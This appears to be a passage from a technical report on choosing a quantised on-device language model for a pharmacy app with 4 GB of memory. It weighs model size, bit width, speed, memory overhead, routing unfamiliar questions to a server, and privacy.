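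### Choosing a model for 4 GB

If the pharmacy app has 4 GB for weights, the developer could use it in four ways. The speed ceilings assume 77 GB/s, as before.

| Option | Weights | Speed ceiling | Evidence about unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4.0 GB | 19 tokens/s | Experiments on several sizes of one family, though not on the effect of 4-bit weights |
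| 4 billion at 8 bits | 4.0 GB | 19 tokens/s | The same experiments, with mixed results against 8 billion |
| 27 billion at 1.125 bits | 3.9 GB | 20 tokens/s | The maker's scores by type of task |
| 1 billion at 4 bits, with a server for unfamiliar questions | 0.5 GB | 154 tokens/s on the phone | None for the whole system |

The comparison between 8 and 4 billion parameters has the best evidence. In Oh and Gobet's psychology experiments, Qwen3 did equally well on unseen experiments at both sizes, while Llama 3 did better at 8 billion than at 3 billion and had a smaller generalisation gap. In medicine, larger models also recalled more facts. However, 4-bit weights lose more precision than 8-bit ones, and no one has directly measured how much of the larger model's advantage this removes on unfamiliar text. If the developer can test only one option first, the 8-billion model is more promising.

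That choice works only if the phone has room for more than the weights. With the extra 1.0 to 2.5 GB that Artificial Analysis measured for other models, the app would need 5.0 to 6.5 GB, far more than it can reliably use on an 8 GB phone. If the app is limited to 4 GB in total, none of the first three options fits. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, with 2 GB of weights, would fit unless its extra memory was at the top of that range. Judging by the Qwen3 results, it might do almost as well as the 8-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar questions.

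The 27-billion-parameter model is a risky choice. It has by far the most parameters, and if PrismML's scores hold up, its knowledge might justify a 9-point loss from compression. But PrismML compares it with the uncompressed original, and the developer needs a comparison with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. Testing both on a few hundred tenancy questions, with a one-minute limit on each answer, would give a better basis for the decision than the published averages.

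The last option is to send unfamiliar questions off the phone, so that the small model doesn't have to generalise. Chen and colleagues describe several ways of sharing work between a phone, a nearby server and a data centre, and note that Apple runs requests on the device when it can and sends those that need more computation to its own servers. Unfamiliar questions are harder to redirect than demanding ones, because the phone has to detect that a question is unfamiliar.

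An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the 1-billion model gets 40% of tenancy questions right and the server gets 90%. If the phone passes on a share s of the tenancy questions, the app's accuracy on them is

accuracy = s × 90% + (1 − s) × 40%

Accuracy is 75% with s = 0.7 and 55% with s = 0.3. To match the 68% of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, s would have to be at least 0.56. The formula also assumes a connection, and without one the phone's accuracy is 40%.

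Larger models aren't necessarily better at recognising questions they can't answer correctly. On a test of avoiding made-up answers, two variants of Qwen3.5 9B scored 24% and 1%, while LFM2.5-2.6B scored 79%. That test concerns facts, and a model could decline an obscure question about a medicine but answer a question about a landlord confidently and wrongly. The phone could also use a separate classifier, but if it mistook a tenancy deposit for a matter of finance, it would have the same weakness as the one in Jha and Paudel's design.

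The phone can also make the opposite mistake, which affects privacy, by sending out a question it should have answered itself. If 80 of every 100 questions are about medicines and the phone wrongly sends 10% of those, 8 health questions leave users' phones. Chen and colleagues write that sending clinical notes off the device can break privacy law. The developer can estimate both error rates before release by collecting a few hundred questions about medicines and a few hundred about other subjects, then counting how many of each the phone would send.
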